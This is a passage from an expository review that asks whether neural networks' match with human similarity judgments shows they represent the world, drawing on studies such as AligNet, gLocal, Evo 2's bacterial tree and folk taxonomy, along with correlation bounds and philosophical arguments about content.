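The challenge by Golechha and colleagues concerns the right angles, and a language model could still organise words by hierarchy in other ways. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, looked for the hierarchy in the similarities between words and asked how it could arise. They found that the closer two words are in WordNet, the more often they occur near each other in text, after allowing for how common each word is. The strength of this association falls roughly exponentially with distance:

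*f*(*d*) = α exp(−β*d*)

One tree of seven words has "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" at the bottom. The fitted values for this tree are α = 1.967 and β = 1.235. The association is 0.57 between words one link apart, 0.17 at two links and 0.01 at four.

A similarity matrix built from these numbers can be split into patterns, each with a strength that shows how much of the matrix it accounts for. The strongest pattern treats all seven words alike. The next separates plants from animals, with a strength of 2.7, followed by the patterns that separate birds from fish and flowers from trees, each with a strength of 1.8. Nava and Wyart proved that broad divisions produce stronger patterns than fine ones in any regular tree of this kind, as long as the association is positive and falls with distance.

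Nava and Wyart then checked this prediction on many trees of 15 words sampled from WordNet. Vectors built only from word counts and Gemma's unembeddings both showed the predicted order of patterns far more clearly than the same vectors with shuffled labels. Vectors calculated from the exponential formula also reproduced the nearly right angles that Park and colleagues reported. Nava and Wyart conclude that the hierarchy in such models need not come from any mechanism devoted to hierarchy.

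This is good evidence of a shared source. The lexicographers who built WordNet used the same language as the people who wrote the training text, and the words the lexicographers put close together in the database are words that writers use together. But the shared source may itself depend on the facts, since people write about owls and birds together partly because owls are birds. We cannot tell from word counts how much of the pattern comes from the animals and how much from habits of writing.

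WordNet distances also depend on choices made by the researchers who calculate them. Some WordNet entries have two parents. For example, "dog" comes under both "canine" and "domestic animal". To get a tree, Nava and Wyart kept the parent that gave the longest path from the top. They then dropped words that had several meanings or were not single tokens in Gemma's vocabulary, and reconnected the remaining words.

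#### Where a language model puts the dolphin

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) examined the activations inside four language models, including for names that span several tokens. They fitted linear maps from an item's activation vector to that of its parent in the hierarchy, with a separate map for each level and each of five domains. They tested each map on branches they had not used to fit it. For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested them on Asia and Africa.

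In Llama 3.1 8B, the maps found the right parent 72 percent of the time for organisms and 93 percent for organisations. Adding and subtracting the vectors for two parents changed the model's answer in the intended direction in 57 percent of the tests on organisms. These results are better evidence than the right angles, because the maps were tested on new branches and the vectors affected the model's output.

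In one error, the map correctly placed the dolphin among the cetaceans, the group of whales and dolphins, but then placed it under fish instead of mammals. Sakata and colleagues had kept only relations that the model answered correctly in a multiple-choice test, so the model could apparently choose "mammal" even though the map produced "fish" from the model's activations. The map may be imprecise, but people make the same mistake because of how dolphins look and live.

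*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) treats WordNet as the ground truth and reports that language models' vectors recover its hierarchy. In one example, a calculation combining "dog" and "wolf" returns "predator". That word covers both animals but describes how they live, whereas WordNet groups them as canines and carnivores. The hierarchy people use in ordinary writing mixes both kinds of group, so a model trained on that writing is likely to mix them too.

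### How far folk classifications agree with science

People classified living things long before biologists built evolutionary trees. In 1997 Alejandro López and colleagues studied how Americans and Itzaj Maya in Guatemala classify the mammals of their own regions, and compared the results with the scientific classification. People within each group largely agreed with one another. Both groups' classifications resembled the scientific one, and departed from it, in similar ways. The Itzaj made finer distinctions than the Americans and took more account of how animals live.

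Later studies with Menominee, other American and lowland Maya groups measured the agreement. The researchers had people sort local animals and plants into piles, built trees from the piles and compared them with scientific trees. The correlations averaged about 0.75 for the basic kinds that people name, such as robins or oaks, and about 0.5 when the researchers included broader groups. Many of the differences arose because people grouped species by appearance, as when the Itzaj Maya put bats with birds.

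So people in very different societies can agree and still make the same mistakes about ancestry. A network that closely matched both groups would reproduce those mistakes. Agreement with several human groups is good evidence that the network has captured something common in human perception, but it cannot replace the missing comparison with biology.

The scientific trees in these studies were classical ones based largely on anatomy, and genetic evidence has since moved some groups, including whales. The anthropologist Scott Atran, who took part in this research, argues that folk and scientific classifications have diverged but still influence each other. He also suggests that scientists may still need folk concepts such as species in practice, even if evolutionary theory could eventually do without them.

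### Evolutionary distance in a genome model

The activations of the DNA model Evo 2 can be compared with evolutionary distances, a standard in which people's judgments of similarity play almost no part. Evo 2 learns to predict DNA sequences, much as a language model predicts text. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, and the chip company NVIDIA developed it with several universities. According to AZoLifeSciences' *Evo 2 AI Model Learns Patterns Across DNA of Life* (2026), it was trained on DNA from more than 100,000 species. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, made the comparison with evolutionary distances in *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025).

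The study used more than 2,400 species of bacteria. The distances between species came from the Genome Taxonomy Database, which places species on a tree according to mutations in 120 genes found across bacteria. The distance between two species is the total length of the branches connecting them. Few people have any opinion about which bacteria are alike, so there is no everyday classification for the model to copy.

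Goodfire took stretches of 4,000 DNA letters from random places in each species' genome, covering about 5 percent of it, and averaged the model's activations over the second half of each stretch. Random sampling matters because, if every species had contributed the same gene, similar activations could have reflected only similar input. The researchers used layer 24 of 32 because its activations best predicted which groups the species belonged to, so the choice of layer already depended on the biological classification.

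Cosine similarity between species generally fell as evolutionary distance grew. The researchers also measured distance along a chain of neighbouring species instead of in a straight line, and this distance rose with evolutionary distance too. The main exceptions involved Mycoplasmatales, unusual bacteria with very small genomes and no cell walls.

Goodfire got the highest correlation, 0.98, by reweighting. It fitted a transformation to ten dimensions in which similarities would follow evolutionary distance as closely as possible. When the researchers left whole branches of the tree out of the fitting, the correlation on those branches was about 0.9. The lower figure is the better guide, because species in the same branch are so alike that a transformation fitted to some of them will almost automatically fit the rest.

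A small group later spent less than five days trying to reproduce the work. They found the same general pattern, but their correlation in the fitted space was 0.50, compared with Goodfire's 0.98. They suspect that differences in how they selected and processed the data explain most of the gap. Their result does not refute Goodfire's, but it makes the higher figure less certain.

#### What the model might be using

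Related bacteria tend to use similar proportions of the four DNA letters and similar short combinations of them, so Evo 2's representations could match the evolutionary tree even if the model does not represent ancestry. Goodfire found that counts of combinations up to four letters long could predict the ten fitted dimensions with a correlation of about 0.9. The model may therefore recognise a species by how often these combinations appear in its DNA.

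This style is a real property of the genomes, not a product of human judgment. But it differs from ancestry, because unrelated species can evolve similar proportions of letters. As with the birds and bicycles in Dujmović and colleagues' simulation, a better test would use items for which style and ancestry conflict, such as closely related bacteria with very different proportions of letters.

*Sequence Modeling Is Not Evolutionary Reasoning* found that protein language models consistently failed to recover evolutionary trees, although they were good at filling in missing parts of a protein. This result and the Evo 2 result may both be right, because the models work on different data and building a tree is harder than fitting a set of distances.

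#### The tree as a human inference

Biologists can't observe billions of years of bacterial evolution, so they infer the tree by lining up genes from living species and finding the history of mutations that best explains the differences. The tree can change depending on which genes they choose and which statistical model of DNA change they use. Branch lengths measure how much the genes have changed rather than elapsed time, because some lineages change faster than others. Bacteria also pass genes directly to unrelated bacteria, so different genes in one cell can have different histories. Goodfire therefore calls such data only approximately ground truth.

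Human choices therefore affect the evolutionary tree too, but differently from the choices behind ratings or WordNet. Biologists can be wrong about the tree, and new genomes can show that they are, as genetic evidence did with whales.

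## Networks trained to agree with human similarity

When engineers train a network to match people's similarity judgments, those judgments are the standard of correctness, so there is no outside check like the one biologists have when new genomes contradict the evolutionary tree and they correct it. Researchers who reweight features only to score a match leave the network unchanged, but engineers who train a network this way replace the original with the fitted version and use it for other tasks.

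When a network has been trained to agree with human similarity judgments, its match with people shows that this training worked, not what the network had already learned from photographs or captions. But if the network also improves on tasks it was not trained for, human similarity judgments may contain information about the world that the network lacked.

### A map that keeps neighbours together

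*Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023) uses the 4.7 million odd-one-out choices in the enlarged THINGS set to train a linear map, x′ = Wx + b, applied to the output of a fixed network. Here x is the network's vector for an image, W is a square matrix and b is a shift.

For each triplet, a computer calculates the three pair similarities from the mapped vectors and converts them into probabilities with the same formula that Hebart and colleagues used to find their dimensions. The penalty is −ln P, where P is the probability of the choice the person made. A change to W that raises P from 0.41 to 0.80 lowers the penalty from 0.89 to 0.22. The computer adjusts W and b to minimize the average penalty.

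This simple map matches human judgments well but distorts the finer similarities between images. Because most THINGS triplets show three unrelated objects, people's choices provide very little information about which two photographs of cats are most alike. With one CLIP network, only 12.2 percent of ImageNet photographs kept the same nearest neighbour after the map was applied.

The method that Muttenthaler and colleagues recommend, called gLocal, adds two terms:

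total penalty = (1 − α) × human penalty + α × neighbour penalty + λ‖W − *m*I‖²

The neighbour penalty grows when a photograph's closest matches differ before and after the map. In the last term, I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and *m* is the average of W's diagonal, so this term pulls W towards scaling every vector by the same amount. α and λ set the balance between the terms. With gLocal, 76.3 percent of the photographs kept the same nearest neighbour after the map.

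| One CLIP network | Original | Simple map | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people's THINGS choices | 46.7% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| Classification from five examples per category | 67.7% | 47.6% | 69.9% |
| Detecting images of an unfamiliar kind (100 is perfect) | 90.2 | 92.8 | 95.2 |

The two maps match human similarity judgments equally well, but the simple one lowers the network's accuracy by 20 percentage points when it learns new categories from five examples each. A close match with human similarity judgments can therefore come with a large loss of other abilities.

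The gains from gLocal depend on the human choices. When the researchers replaced people's odd-one-out choices with different ones and fitted the map to those, it either had no effect or made performance much worse.

A linear map and 1,854 photographs were enough, so the CLIP networks must already have contained most of the information needed to group objects as people do. Networks trained on ImageNet's labels gained much less from gLocal, and nothing on most tasks. The researchers suspect these networks lack some of the concepts people use.

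### Ten million synthetic choices

The THINGS photographs are too few for retraining a whole network. When Muttenthaler and colleagues tried it for *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, a 2024 preprint that *Nature* published in 2025, the retrained networks nearly always did worse than the originals at classifying ImageNet photographs from one example per category. So the team used one network to produce human-like choices for the others, in a procedure called AligNet:

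1. They fitted a linear map to SigLIP, a large network that had learned to match images with text. This was the "teacher". The target was not each person's single choice but the probabilities that VICE had estimated from all the choices, so the teacher also learned where people tend to disagree. Its agreement with THINGS choices rose from 44.2 to 61.7 percent, against a reliability ceiling of 66.7 percent.
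2. They sorted ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs into clusters, using the fitted teacher's vectors. Then they drew ten million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another.
3. They calculated the teacher's probabilities for the three possible odd ones out in each triplet. No person judged any of these triplets.
4. They adjusted the weights of other networks, the "students", until the students' probabilities were close to the teacher's. A penalty kept the weights from moving far from their starting values.

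The students therefore learn from predicted judgments, and only new judgments from people can show how far they have inherited the teacher's mistakes.

### The Levels judgments

Levels, a dataset collected by Muttenthaler and colleagues, contains odd-one-out choices from 473 people. Each person saw 330 triplets of ImageNet photographs, and five people judged each triplet. Broad triplets had photographs from three different categories, fine triplets had three from the same category, and boundary triplets had two from one category and one from another. To keep ImageNet's many dog breeds from dominating, the researchers sampled from 717 groups based on WordNet.

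The ceiling is how often one person's choice matched the majority of the others who saw the same triplet. The table gives each network's agreement with the majority before and after AligNet training, in percent. Guessing would score 33.3%.

| Network, and what it first learned from | Broad | Fine | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L, category labels | 35.5 → 68.6 | 40.8 → 59.5 | 93.7 → 94.2 |
| CapPa, captions | 43.0 → 66.1 | 49.4 → 60.2 | 70.4 → 93.1 |
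| SigLIP (smaller version), images with text | 46.9 → 68.5 | 53.4 → 60.9 | 82.0 → 93.8 |
| DINOv1, images alone | 52.4 → 65.7 | 62.9 → 62.9 | 90.1 → 94.0 |
| DINOv2, images alone | 57.4 → 68.6 | 57.7 → 62.2 | 89.7 → 93.5 |
| Reliability ceiling | 61.9 | 65.9 | 89.2 |

Accuracy improved most on the broad triplets, where ViT-L went from barely above chance to above the ceiling. No network reached the ceiling on the fine triplets, and DINOv1 did not improve on them at all. This fits the training signal, which came from THINGS choices that mostly concern broad differences.

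Only part of the gain came from human data. Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the procedure with a teacher they had not fitted to human choices. This teacher raised ViT-L's score on broad triplets from 35.5 to 57.8 percent, about two-thirds of its total gain. The same teacher lowered DINOv2's score from 57.4 to 49.4 percent, so DINOv2's whole improvement depended on the human choices.

### What a trained match can still show

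As with fitted weights, scores from before the training are better evidence of differences between networks. After AligNet training, the five networks in the table differ by at most three percentage points on broad triplets, down from 22.

Two datasets can test whether the trained networks learned a general pattern or only their training examples. Levels is a fairly weak test, because its photographs come from ImageNet and the students may have seen some of them, though not the human choices. Peterson and colleagues' ratings are a better test, because they use different photographs and a different task. On the mixed set, the correlation of a ViT-B network with people's ratings rose from 0.09 to 0.70. On the sets that each show only one kind of thing, the average correlation rose from 0.23 to 0.45 for ViT-B and stayed at about 0.47 for DINOv1.

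A more pointed test used images on which the models disagreed, as Avitan and Golan recommend. The researchers compared two versions of ViT-B, one trained on human-like choices from the fitted teacher and one trained with the unfitted teacher. They selected the 200 pairs of same-category photographs that the two versions treated most differently, then asked 49 people to rate how similar the content of each pair was, ignoring superficial features. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with the first version's similarities and at −0.12 with the second's. The instruction to ignore superficial features probably helped the first version, because the second seemed to respond to features such as colour and style.

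Response times provide another test, since the networks weren't trained on them. People took a median of 2.0 seconds on boundary triplets and 3.3 on broad ones, and they were slower on triplets that divided them. The researchers measured each network's uncertainty by the entropy of its three probabilities, which is high when they are nearly equal. On broad triplets, the original networks' entropies had correlations with response times of between −0.01 and 0.18. After training, the correlations were about 0.5 according to the main text, though the supplement puts them nearer 0.4. However, the networks did train on estimates of how divided people were, so this test is not fully independent of their training.

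Networks could also be tested on a new kind of similarity question. In *Aligned Machine*, Li, Groos and Bent (2026) showed 115 people two pairs of items and had them pick the more similar pair, much as Cutzu and Edelman's participants did with computer-made shapes. The items were words, pictures or a mixture of the two. The twelve standard models tested agreed only partly with people. Running AligNet's students on the picture pairs would show whether what they learned from odd-one-out choices carries over to this task.

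Individual differences in similarity judgments are harder to capture. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* reports that models that predict people's brain responses matched human judgments better overall after being tuned to generic similarity judgments. But the models reproduced how closely one person's judgments resemble another's only when the researchers tuned each person's model to that person's own judgments.

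### Better performance on other tasks

Before AligNet training, ViT-B placed lizards close to some plants and fruits, because the photographs had similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Afterwards it placed them near other animals. Lizards are animals regardless of how people judge them, so here matching human similarity judgments corrected a factual error. If such corrections are common, a network trained this way should learn new categories from fewer examples and make fewer mistakes on unfamiliar images.

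Muttenthaler and colleagues found that training networks to agree with human similarity judgments improved accuracy with one labelled example per category in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that people recognise but networks tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by an average of 5.6 percentage points. Results on distorted images and on drawings or sculptures were mixed, and the SigLIP networks got slightly worse on both kinds of image.

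But the control with the unfitted teacher weakens the argument from few-shot learning. Most of the one-example gain remained without any human similarity data, so it came from the teacher network and the training method. Using the fitted teacher added a small, consistent and statistically significant improvement, and only this improvement supports the claim about human similarity.

#### The U-shaped result

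Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, give a theoretical reason why matching people should help, and also why a partial match might not. Suppose a teacher helps a learner to place a new object by answering questions such as "is it closer to A than to B?" Each answer is wrong, by the learner's own standard of similarity, with probability ε. The information in one answer, in bits, is

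C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

With ε = 0.1, each answer gives 0.53 bits, so the learner needs about twice as many answers as a perfectly matched one. With ε = 0.3, each answer gives 0.12 bits, and with ε = 0.5 the answers are useless. With ε = 0.9, each answer gives 0.53 bits again, because a learner who knows that most answers are wrong can reverse them. Performance should therefore be good when ε is near 0 or 1 and worst when it is near 0.5.

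Sucholutsky and Griffiths then used the ratings from Peterson and colleagues to compare 491 existing image networks, none of which they had tuned to match people. The table shows average accuracy for the five networks that matched people best, the five closest to the average match and the five that matched worst.

| Test images | Best match | Average match | Worst match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
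| Paintings, toys, statues and similar | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

Learning from a few examples followed the same pattern. The networks that best matched human similarity judgments did best, but improving a poor match only to a middling one might make results worse.

The U shape in the data differs somewhat from the one in the theory, however. In the theory, the low point is at ε = 0.5, where the network's answers are unrelated to people's, but in the data it is at the average network, whose similarities partly resemble people's. The worst-matched networks are probably near ε = 0.5, where the theory predicts the poorest results, rather than near 0.9, so their success needs another explanation. One family of networks, BEiT, combined a very low match with very good few-shot learning, so the left side of the U may reflect how particular families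 were built.

Comparing existing networks cannot show that a better match to human similarity judgments causes better performance, because training on a larger version of ImageNet tended to raise both. AligNet provides better evidence on causes because the researchers changed the match and kept the starting network the same. The relation that Sucholutsky and Griffiths found was strongest for photographs like those people had rated, weaker for pictures of clothing, and weakest for handwritten digits.

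#### Which human judgments help

The kind of judgment matters too. In *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) tuned several networks on NIGHTS, a set of about 20,000 triplets of computer-generated images. People picked which of two images was more like a third, and the set includes only triplets on which six to ten people all agreed. The images in a triplet show roughly the same content but differ in layout, pose, colour or the number of objects.

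The tuned networks were better at counting objects and at finding other pictures of the same object. Tuning on these intermediate judgments helped more than tuning on judgments about small pixel changes or broad meaning. When the task was to label each part of an image, tuning improved DINO on all ten measures but DINOv2 on only six. On one dataset, the overlap between DINOv2's labeled regions and the correct ones fell from 0.686 to 0.635. Sundaram and colleagues warn that tuning can reduce performance on natural images that a network already handles well. However, some of these datasets had influenced DINOv2's original training, which complicates the comparison.

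Training on broad categories alone may also give networks part of what they learn from human choices. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) reports that networks trained to sort ImageNet into only 2 to 64 classes matched the THINGS judgments better than any other network in its comparison. The classes came from other networks' representations or from raw pixels, and the training used no similarity judgments.

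### Benchmarks with human labels

Most of these tests count an answer as right when it matches a category that people chose, and people's categories also shape their similarity judgments. A network fitted to human similarity may therefore do better on them because it has learned how people sort things, whether or not those categories reflect anything beyond human judgment.

The pattern of gains supports this worry. Some of the largest gains were on BREEDS, a benchmark that groups ImageNet's classes under broad headings from WordNet. A network might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognise poodles as dogs. In the 2023 study, gLocal raised one CLIP network's accuracy on a BREEDS task from 65.3 to 71.9 percent. The gain was only 0.8 points for 100 narrower categories and 0.4 points for textures.

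The AligNet results suggest even more clearly that BREEDS tests much the same thing that networks learn from the synthetic human-like choices. A network that started from random weights and trained only on those choices did almost as well on BREEDS as networks with ordinary training. On ImageNet's narrower classes, with one example per class, it reached about 27 percent accuracy, compared with 56 percent for a SigLIP network of the same size.

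ImageNet-A has a related problem. It contains photographs that people recognise and networks get wrong, so making a network more like people is an obvious way to improve its score. Other benefits depend on people even more directly. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) is about using brain recordings to work out what someone is seeing, and *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found that networks whose broad similarities match people's are easier for people to interpret. Both results are useful, but a better match with human minds would produce them even if human similarity judgments were wrong about the objects.

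The objection has limits, because human labels are often true. "Animal" is a human word, but lizards and birds do share an ancestor that they don't share with ferns. A network that learns from human choices to group lizards with birds and away from plants has learned something correct about living things. However, the benchmarks reward it equally for groupings that are only conventional, and would penalise it for departing from people where people are wrong. The same training could also move whales closer to sharks, although whales are mammals.

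### Scoring by physical outcomes

Sucholutsky and Griffiths acknowledge that people designed their tasks or can easily solve them. They argue that for problems such as protein folding and drug design, a network should match the physical or mathematical laws involved rather than people.

Of the tests above, depth estimation comes closest to this. The network predicts how far each part of a scene is from the camera, and the correct answers come from depth sensors or the geometry of computer-generated scenes. Sundaram and colleagues report that tuning on NIGHTS improved 27 of 36 depth scores. DINO improved on 17 of its 18, but often only slightly. Its error on one set of indoor scenes, for example, fell from 1.034 to 1.032. DINOv2 improved on 10 of its 18, and got worse on five of the six scores for those same indoor scenes.

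This is modest evidence that human similarity judgments contain information about physical layout, which is plausible because the people who judged the NIGHTS images were comparing layouts. Repeating the tuning with shuffled choices would show how much of the gain comes from the judgments rather than from further training of any kind.

A simple experiment could test whether similarity between objects tracks their physical properties. A researcher could photograph a few hundred objects, drop each into a tank of water and record whether it floats. A simple classifier would be trained on a network's vectors for five photographs of objects that float and five of objects that sink, then predict whether the rest float. The test would compare the original network, one tuned with an unfitted teacher and one tuned to human similarity judgments.

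Human similarity judgments should help a network predict whether most objects float, since people group wooden things together and most wood floats. But pumice is a rock that floats, and ebony is a wood that sinks. A researcher would need enough such exceptions to score them separately. If a network tuned to human judgments improved on oak and granite but got worse on pumice and ebony, the judgments would have helped only where people's grouping of materials matches their density.

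## What a match shows about content

Human similarity judgments agree with independent measures for some items but not for others, as they would for floating and sinking. For many items, nobody has an independent measure to compare the judgments with.

| Items | Independent measure | How human similarity compares |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-made shapes | The numbers that generated them | Recovers their arrangement |
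| Local animals and plants | Scientific trees | Correlates about 0.75 for basic kinds, about 0.5 with broader groups included |
| Musical notes | Frequency | Follows it, except that notes an octave apart seem especially alike |
| Hues | Wavelength | Joins the two ends of the spectrum |
| Everyday objects | None agreed | Unknown |
| Species of bacteria | Evolutionary tree | Most people have no opinion |

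A network that closely matched people's similarity judgments of the computer-made shapes would probably also match the numbers used to generate them. A network that exactly matched people's judgments of hues would not match the differences in wavelength. Most of the large studies use everyday objects, where researchers have the most difficulty distinguishing structure specific to human judgment from structure in the objects themselves.

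### Two matches in a row

Anyone who treats a match with people as evidence about the world reasons that the network represents the world because its similarities match people's and people's similarities match the world. This doesn't follow, even if "represents the world" means only that the network's similarities match a world structure, because two things can each correlate well with a third and poorly with each other.

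Let *a* be the correlation between the network and people, and *b* the correlation between people and the world. The correlation *c* between the network and the world can then lie anywhere in this range:

*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) ≤ *c* ≤ *ab* + √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

The formula comes from treating each correlation as the cosine of an angle between two lists of similarities, after subtracting each list's average. A correlation of 0.6 is an angle of about 53 degrees. If the network's list is at that angle from people's, and people's is at that angle from the world's, the network's list can be as much as 106 degrees from the world's, so their correlation can be as low as −0.28. If both correlations are 0.8, each angle is about 37 degrees, and the network's list can be at most 74 degrees from the world's, a correlation of 0.28.

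| Network with people (*a*) | People with world (*b*) | Lowest *c* | *ab* | Highest *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.28 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.12 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The product *ab* is the correlation to expect between the network and the world if the network's departures from human judgments are unrelated to the world. The rows with *b* at 0.75 and 0.5 use the agreement between folk classifications and scientific trees. A network that correlated 0.8 with people's sorting of basic kinds would have to correlate at least 0.20 with the scientific tree. With broader groups included, the correlation with the tree could be negative.

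Suppose a network's similarities correlate with people's ratings at *a*, and those ratings correlate with a structure in the world at *b*. The network's similarities are certain to correlate positively with that structure only if *a*² + *b*² is greater than 1. VGG's raw similarities accounted for 27 percent of the variance in people's ratings of fruit, so *a*² is 0.27, and people's ratings would have to correlate above 0.85 with a world structure to guarantee a positive correlation between VGG and that structure. These limits hold only if all three correlations come from the same pairs of items, so a researcher who takes *a* from one study and *b* from another cannot rely on them.

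### The four animals again

In the invented example of the cow, horse, whale and shark, the network's similarities correlate 0.94 with people's judgments, which correlate 0.43 with evolutionary descent. The network's correlation with descent must therefore lie between 0.11 and 0.71. It is 0.34, a little below the 0.41 expected if the network were related to descent only through its match with people's judgments.

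The partial correlation measures this shortfall. It is the correlation that remains between the network and descent after removing whatever the human ranks predict in each:

(*c* − *ab*) / √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) = (0.34 − 0.41) / 0.30 = −0.23

The result is negative because the network differs from people in only one respect, and that difference takes it further from the evolutionary tree. It ranks whales as more similar to horses than to cows, although whales are more closely related to cows.

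Another network might keep the human order of those two pairs but rank whale-cow ahead of whale-shark. It would also correlate 0.94 with people, but its correlation with descent would be 0.68 and its partial correlation 0.90. A researcher who had only the correlations with people could not tell the two networks apart.

Six pairs can only illustrate the point, because a single swap determines the sign of the result. A study with thousands of pairs could calculate the same figure for any target that has a world structure. Igali and Shamoi did something similar when they removed the effect of CIELAB distance from their networks' match with colour names, but both of their targets described human responses.

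Noisy ratings can make a partial correlation misleading. If people's true similarities correlate 0.9 with a network and 0.6 with the world, and the network is related to the world only through them, then the network correlates 0.54 with the world. If researchers have only a few ratings for each pair, and these correlate 0.8 with the true similarities, the ratings correlate 0.72 with the network and 0.48 with the world. The partial correlation between the network and the world, controlling for the ratings, is then 0.32, although it would be 0 if the true similarities were used. The network would appear to contain information about the world that people lack, when it only reflects people's similarities more reliably than the ratings do. GPT-4o's ratings of rocks could produce this result, because most pairs of rocks had only one or two human ratings.

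### Reasons to expect human similarity to fit the world

The argument from two matches would be stronger if human similarity judgments usually fitted the world closely. Roger Shepard, who had compared people's memories of the shapes of US states, later gave a reason to expect this, arguing that evolution had adapted minds to lasting regularities in their surroundings.

In 1987 Shepard applied the idea to generalisation. An animal that finds one berry edible has to guess which other things are edible too, without knowing how wide the class of edible things is. Averaging over the possible classes gives a probability that falls roughly exponentially with distance from the berry. Sanders and colleagues used this rule to predict how people sort rocks. In 1994 he argued that human colour vision has three dimensions because natural daylight varies in about three ways, so three dimensions let people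 discount changes in the light and see the lasting colours of surfaces.

These arguments support some matches better than others. Evolution could favour a sense of similarity that helped people find food and avoid danger, but the ancestry of whales made little difference to survival compared with their teeth, size and habitat. People's ability to recover the arrangement of computer-made shapes fits Shepard's view, and so does their grouping of whales with sharks, if habitat is the relevant structure in the world. Shepard's 1987 rule also describes how generalisation falls with distance in a psychological space, and a space could follow that rule while placing many items wrongly.

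In "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis", Huh and colleagues argue that networks trained on different data and tasks converge on one statistical model of the reality that produced the data. They reason that a network with more tasks has fewer ways to do all of them well, that a larger network is more likely to find a solution that works for all of them, and that training favours simple solutions. If they are right, the representations of networks and people match because both match the world.

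Networks may converge on what people photograph and write about, because the images and text come from people. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' preference for human-like systems might make networks more alike, and that images and text do not contain all the same information. Image networks and language models also agree only partly. The best score was 0.16 out of a possible 1 on Huh and colleagues' measure, which is the share of an item's nearest neighbours that two networks have in common.

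The mathematical argument for convergence assumes that each observation preserves all the information about the event behind it, which neither captions nor photographs do. The representation it predicts also depends on how often things occur together in the data, so a collection with 120 breeds of dog would lead to a different structure from one with three. Convergence on the predicted structure would show that networks had accurately learned the statistics of the collection.

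### Why similarity alone leaves content open

So far, "represents the world" has meant only that two sets of similarities agree. But a state's content is what the state is about, which is separate from whether it is accurate. A town map with a bridge in the wrong place is still a map of the town. Similarly, a network's states could be about animals even if the similarities among them matched evolutionary descent poorly, though some of those states would then be wrong.

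A close match between a network's representations and human similarity judgments does not show what those representations are about. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives the example of a frog whose patterns of brain activity happen to be related to one another in the same way as the asteroids in a distant galaxy. The frog's brain does not represent the asteroids, because they have nothing to do with anything the frog does.

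Philosophers argued about this problem well before RSA. Paul Churchland proposed that a concept's content is its position in a space of neural activations, so two people have similar concepts if their activations occupy similar positions. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that positions can be compared only between spaces with the same dimensions. A dimension counts as sweetness rather than size because of what it stands for, so Churchland's account explained the content of positions by assuming that the dimensions already had content.

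An animal at position (2, 0) could be one that is large and does not swim, or one that has fur and no teeth. The position is the same in both cases, so it does not determine which description is correct.

Churchland replied in 1998 that the distances between positions matter, not their coordinates. He relied on work by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, who had compared networks with different numbers of units by correlating the distances between their activation vectors. Their method measures second-order resemblance and is essentially RSA. It answers part of the objection because it can compare spaces with different numbers of dimensions.

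A matching pattern of distances does not settle what the representations are about, because many sets of things can have the same pattern. The cosines in the four-animal example would describe four towns equally well, with two close together in the north and two close together in the south. Researchers know that one row of the matrix belongs to the whale because they gave the network the word "whale" or a picture of one. This link between input and vector identifies each item, while the similarities describe only how the items are arranged.

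### Colour similarity as evidence of representing the world

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet five conditions philosophers have set for mental representation. On their account, a model's states carry information about the world, affect its output and support familiar kinds of reasoning. The structure of these states mirrors the structure of what they represent, and a process of selection produced them.

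As evidence on structure, Goldstein and Levinstein cite a study of colour words by Abdou and colleagues, which they say found relationships that mirror human judgments of colour similarity. They then cite the philosopher David Rosenthal, who held that similarities among colour experiences correspond to patterns in what the experiences represent. They give wavelength as an example and conclude that language models may meet this condition too.

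That conclusion requires human colour similarity to match wavelength, which it does not. The models in the study matched CIELAB, not wavelength. The evidence that Goldstein and Levinstein cite supports the claim that language models partly share the structure of human colour similarity. Nothing separately supports the further step to a physical property of light.

Other evidence in the same paper is more useful because it involves structures that do not depend on how alike things seem. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed GPT-3 grids of zeros containing a single 1, with examples of how to name the 1's position. After examples from only some directions, such as north and east, GPT-3 could name the others, and it could also do the task on rotated grids. In another study, researchers trained a model called Othello-GPT on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A separate classifier could then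 identify from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. When the researchers edited the activations, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly.

Goldstein and Levinstein do not claim that structure is enough for content. They point out that several networks of physical properties could stand in the same relations, so structure alone would leave open which properties a model's states refer to. Their other conditions would have to settle the question. This is a reasonable defence of their overall case, but it means the colour result alone cannot connect a model's states to light.

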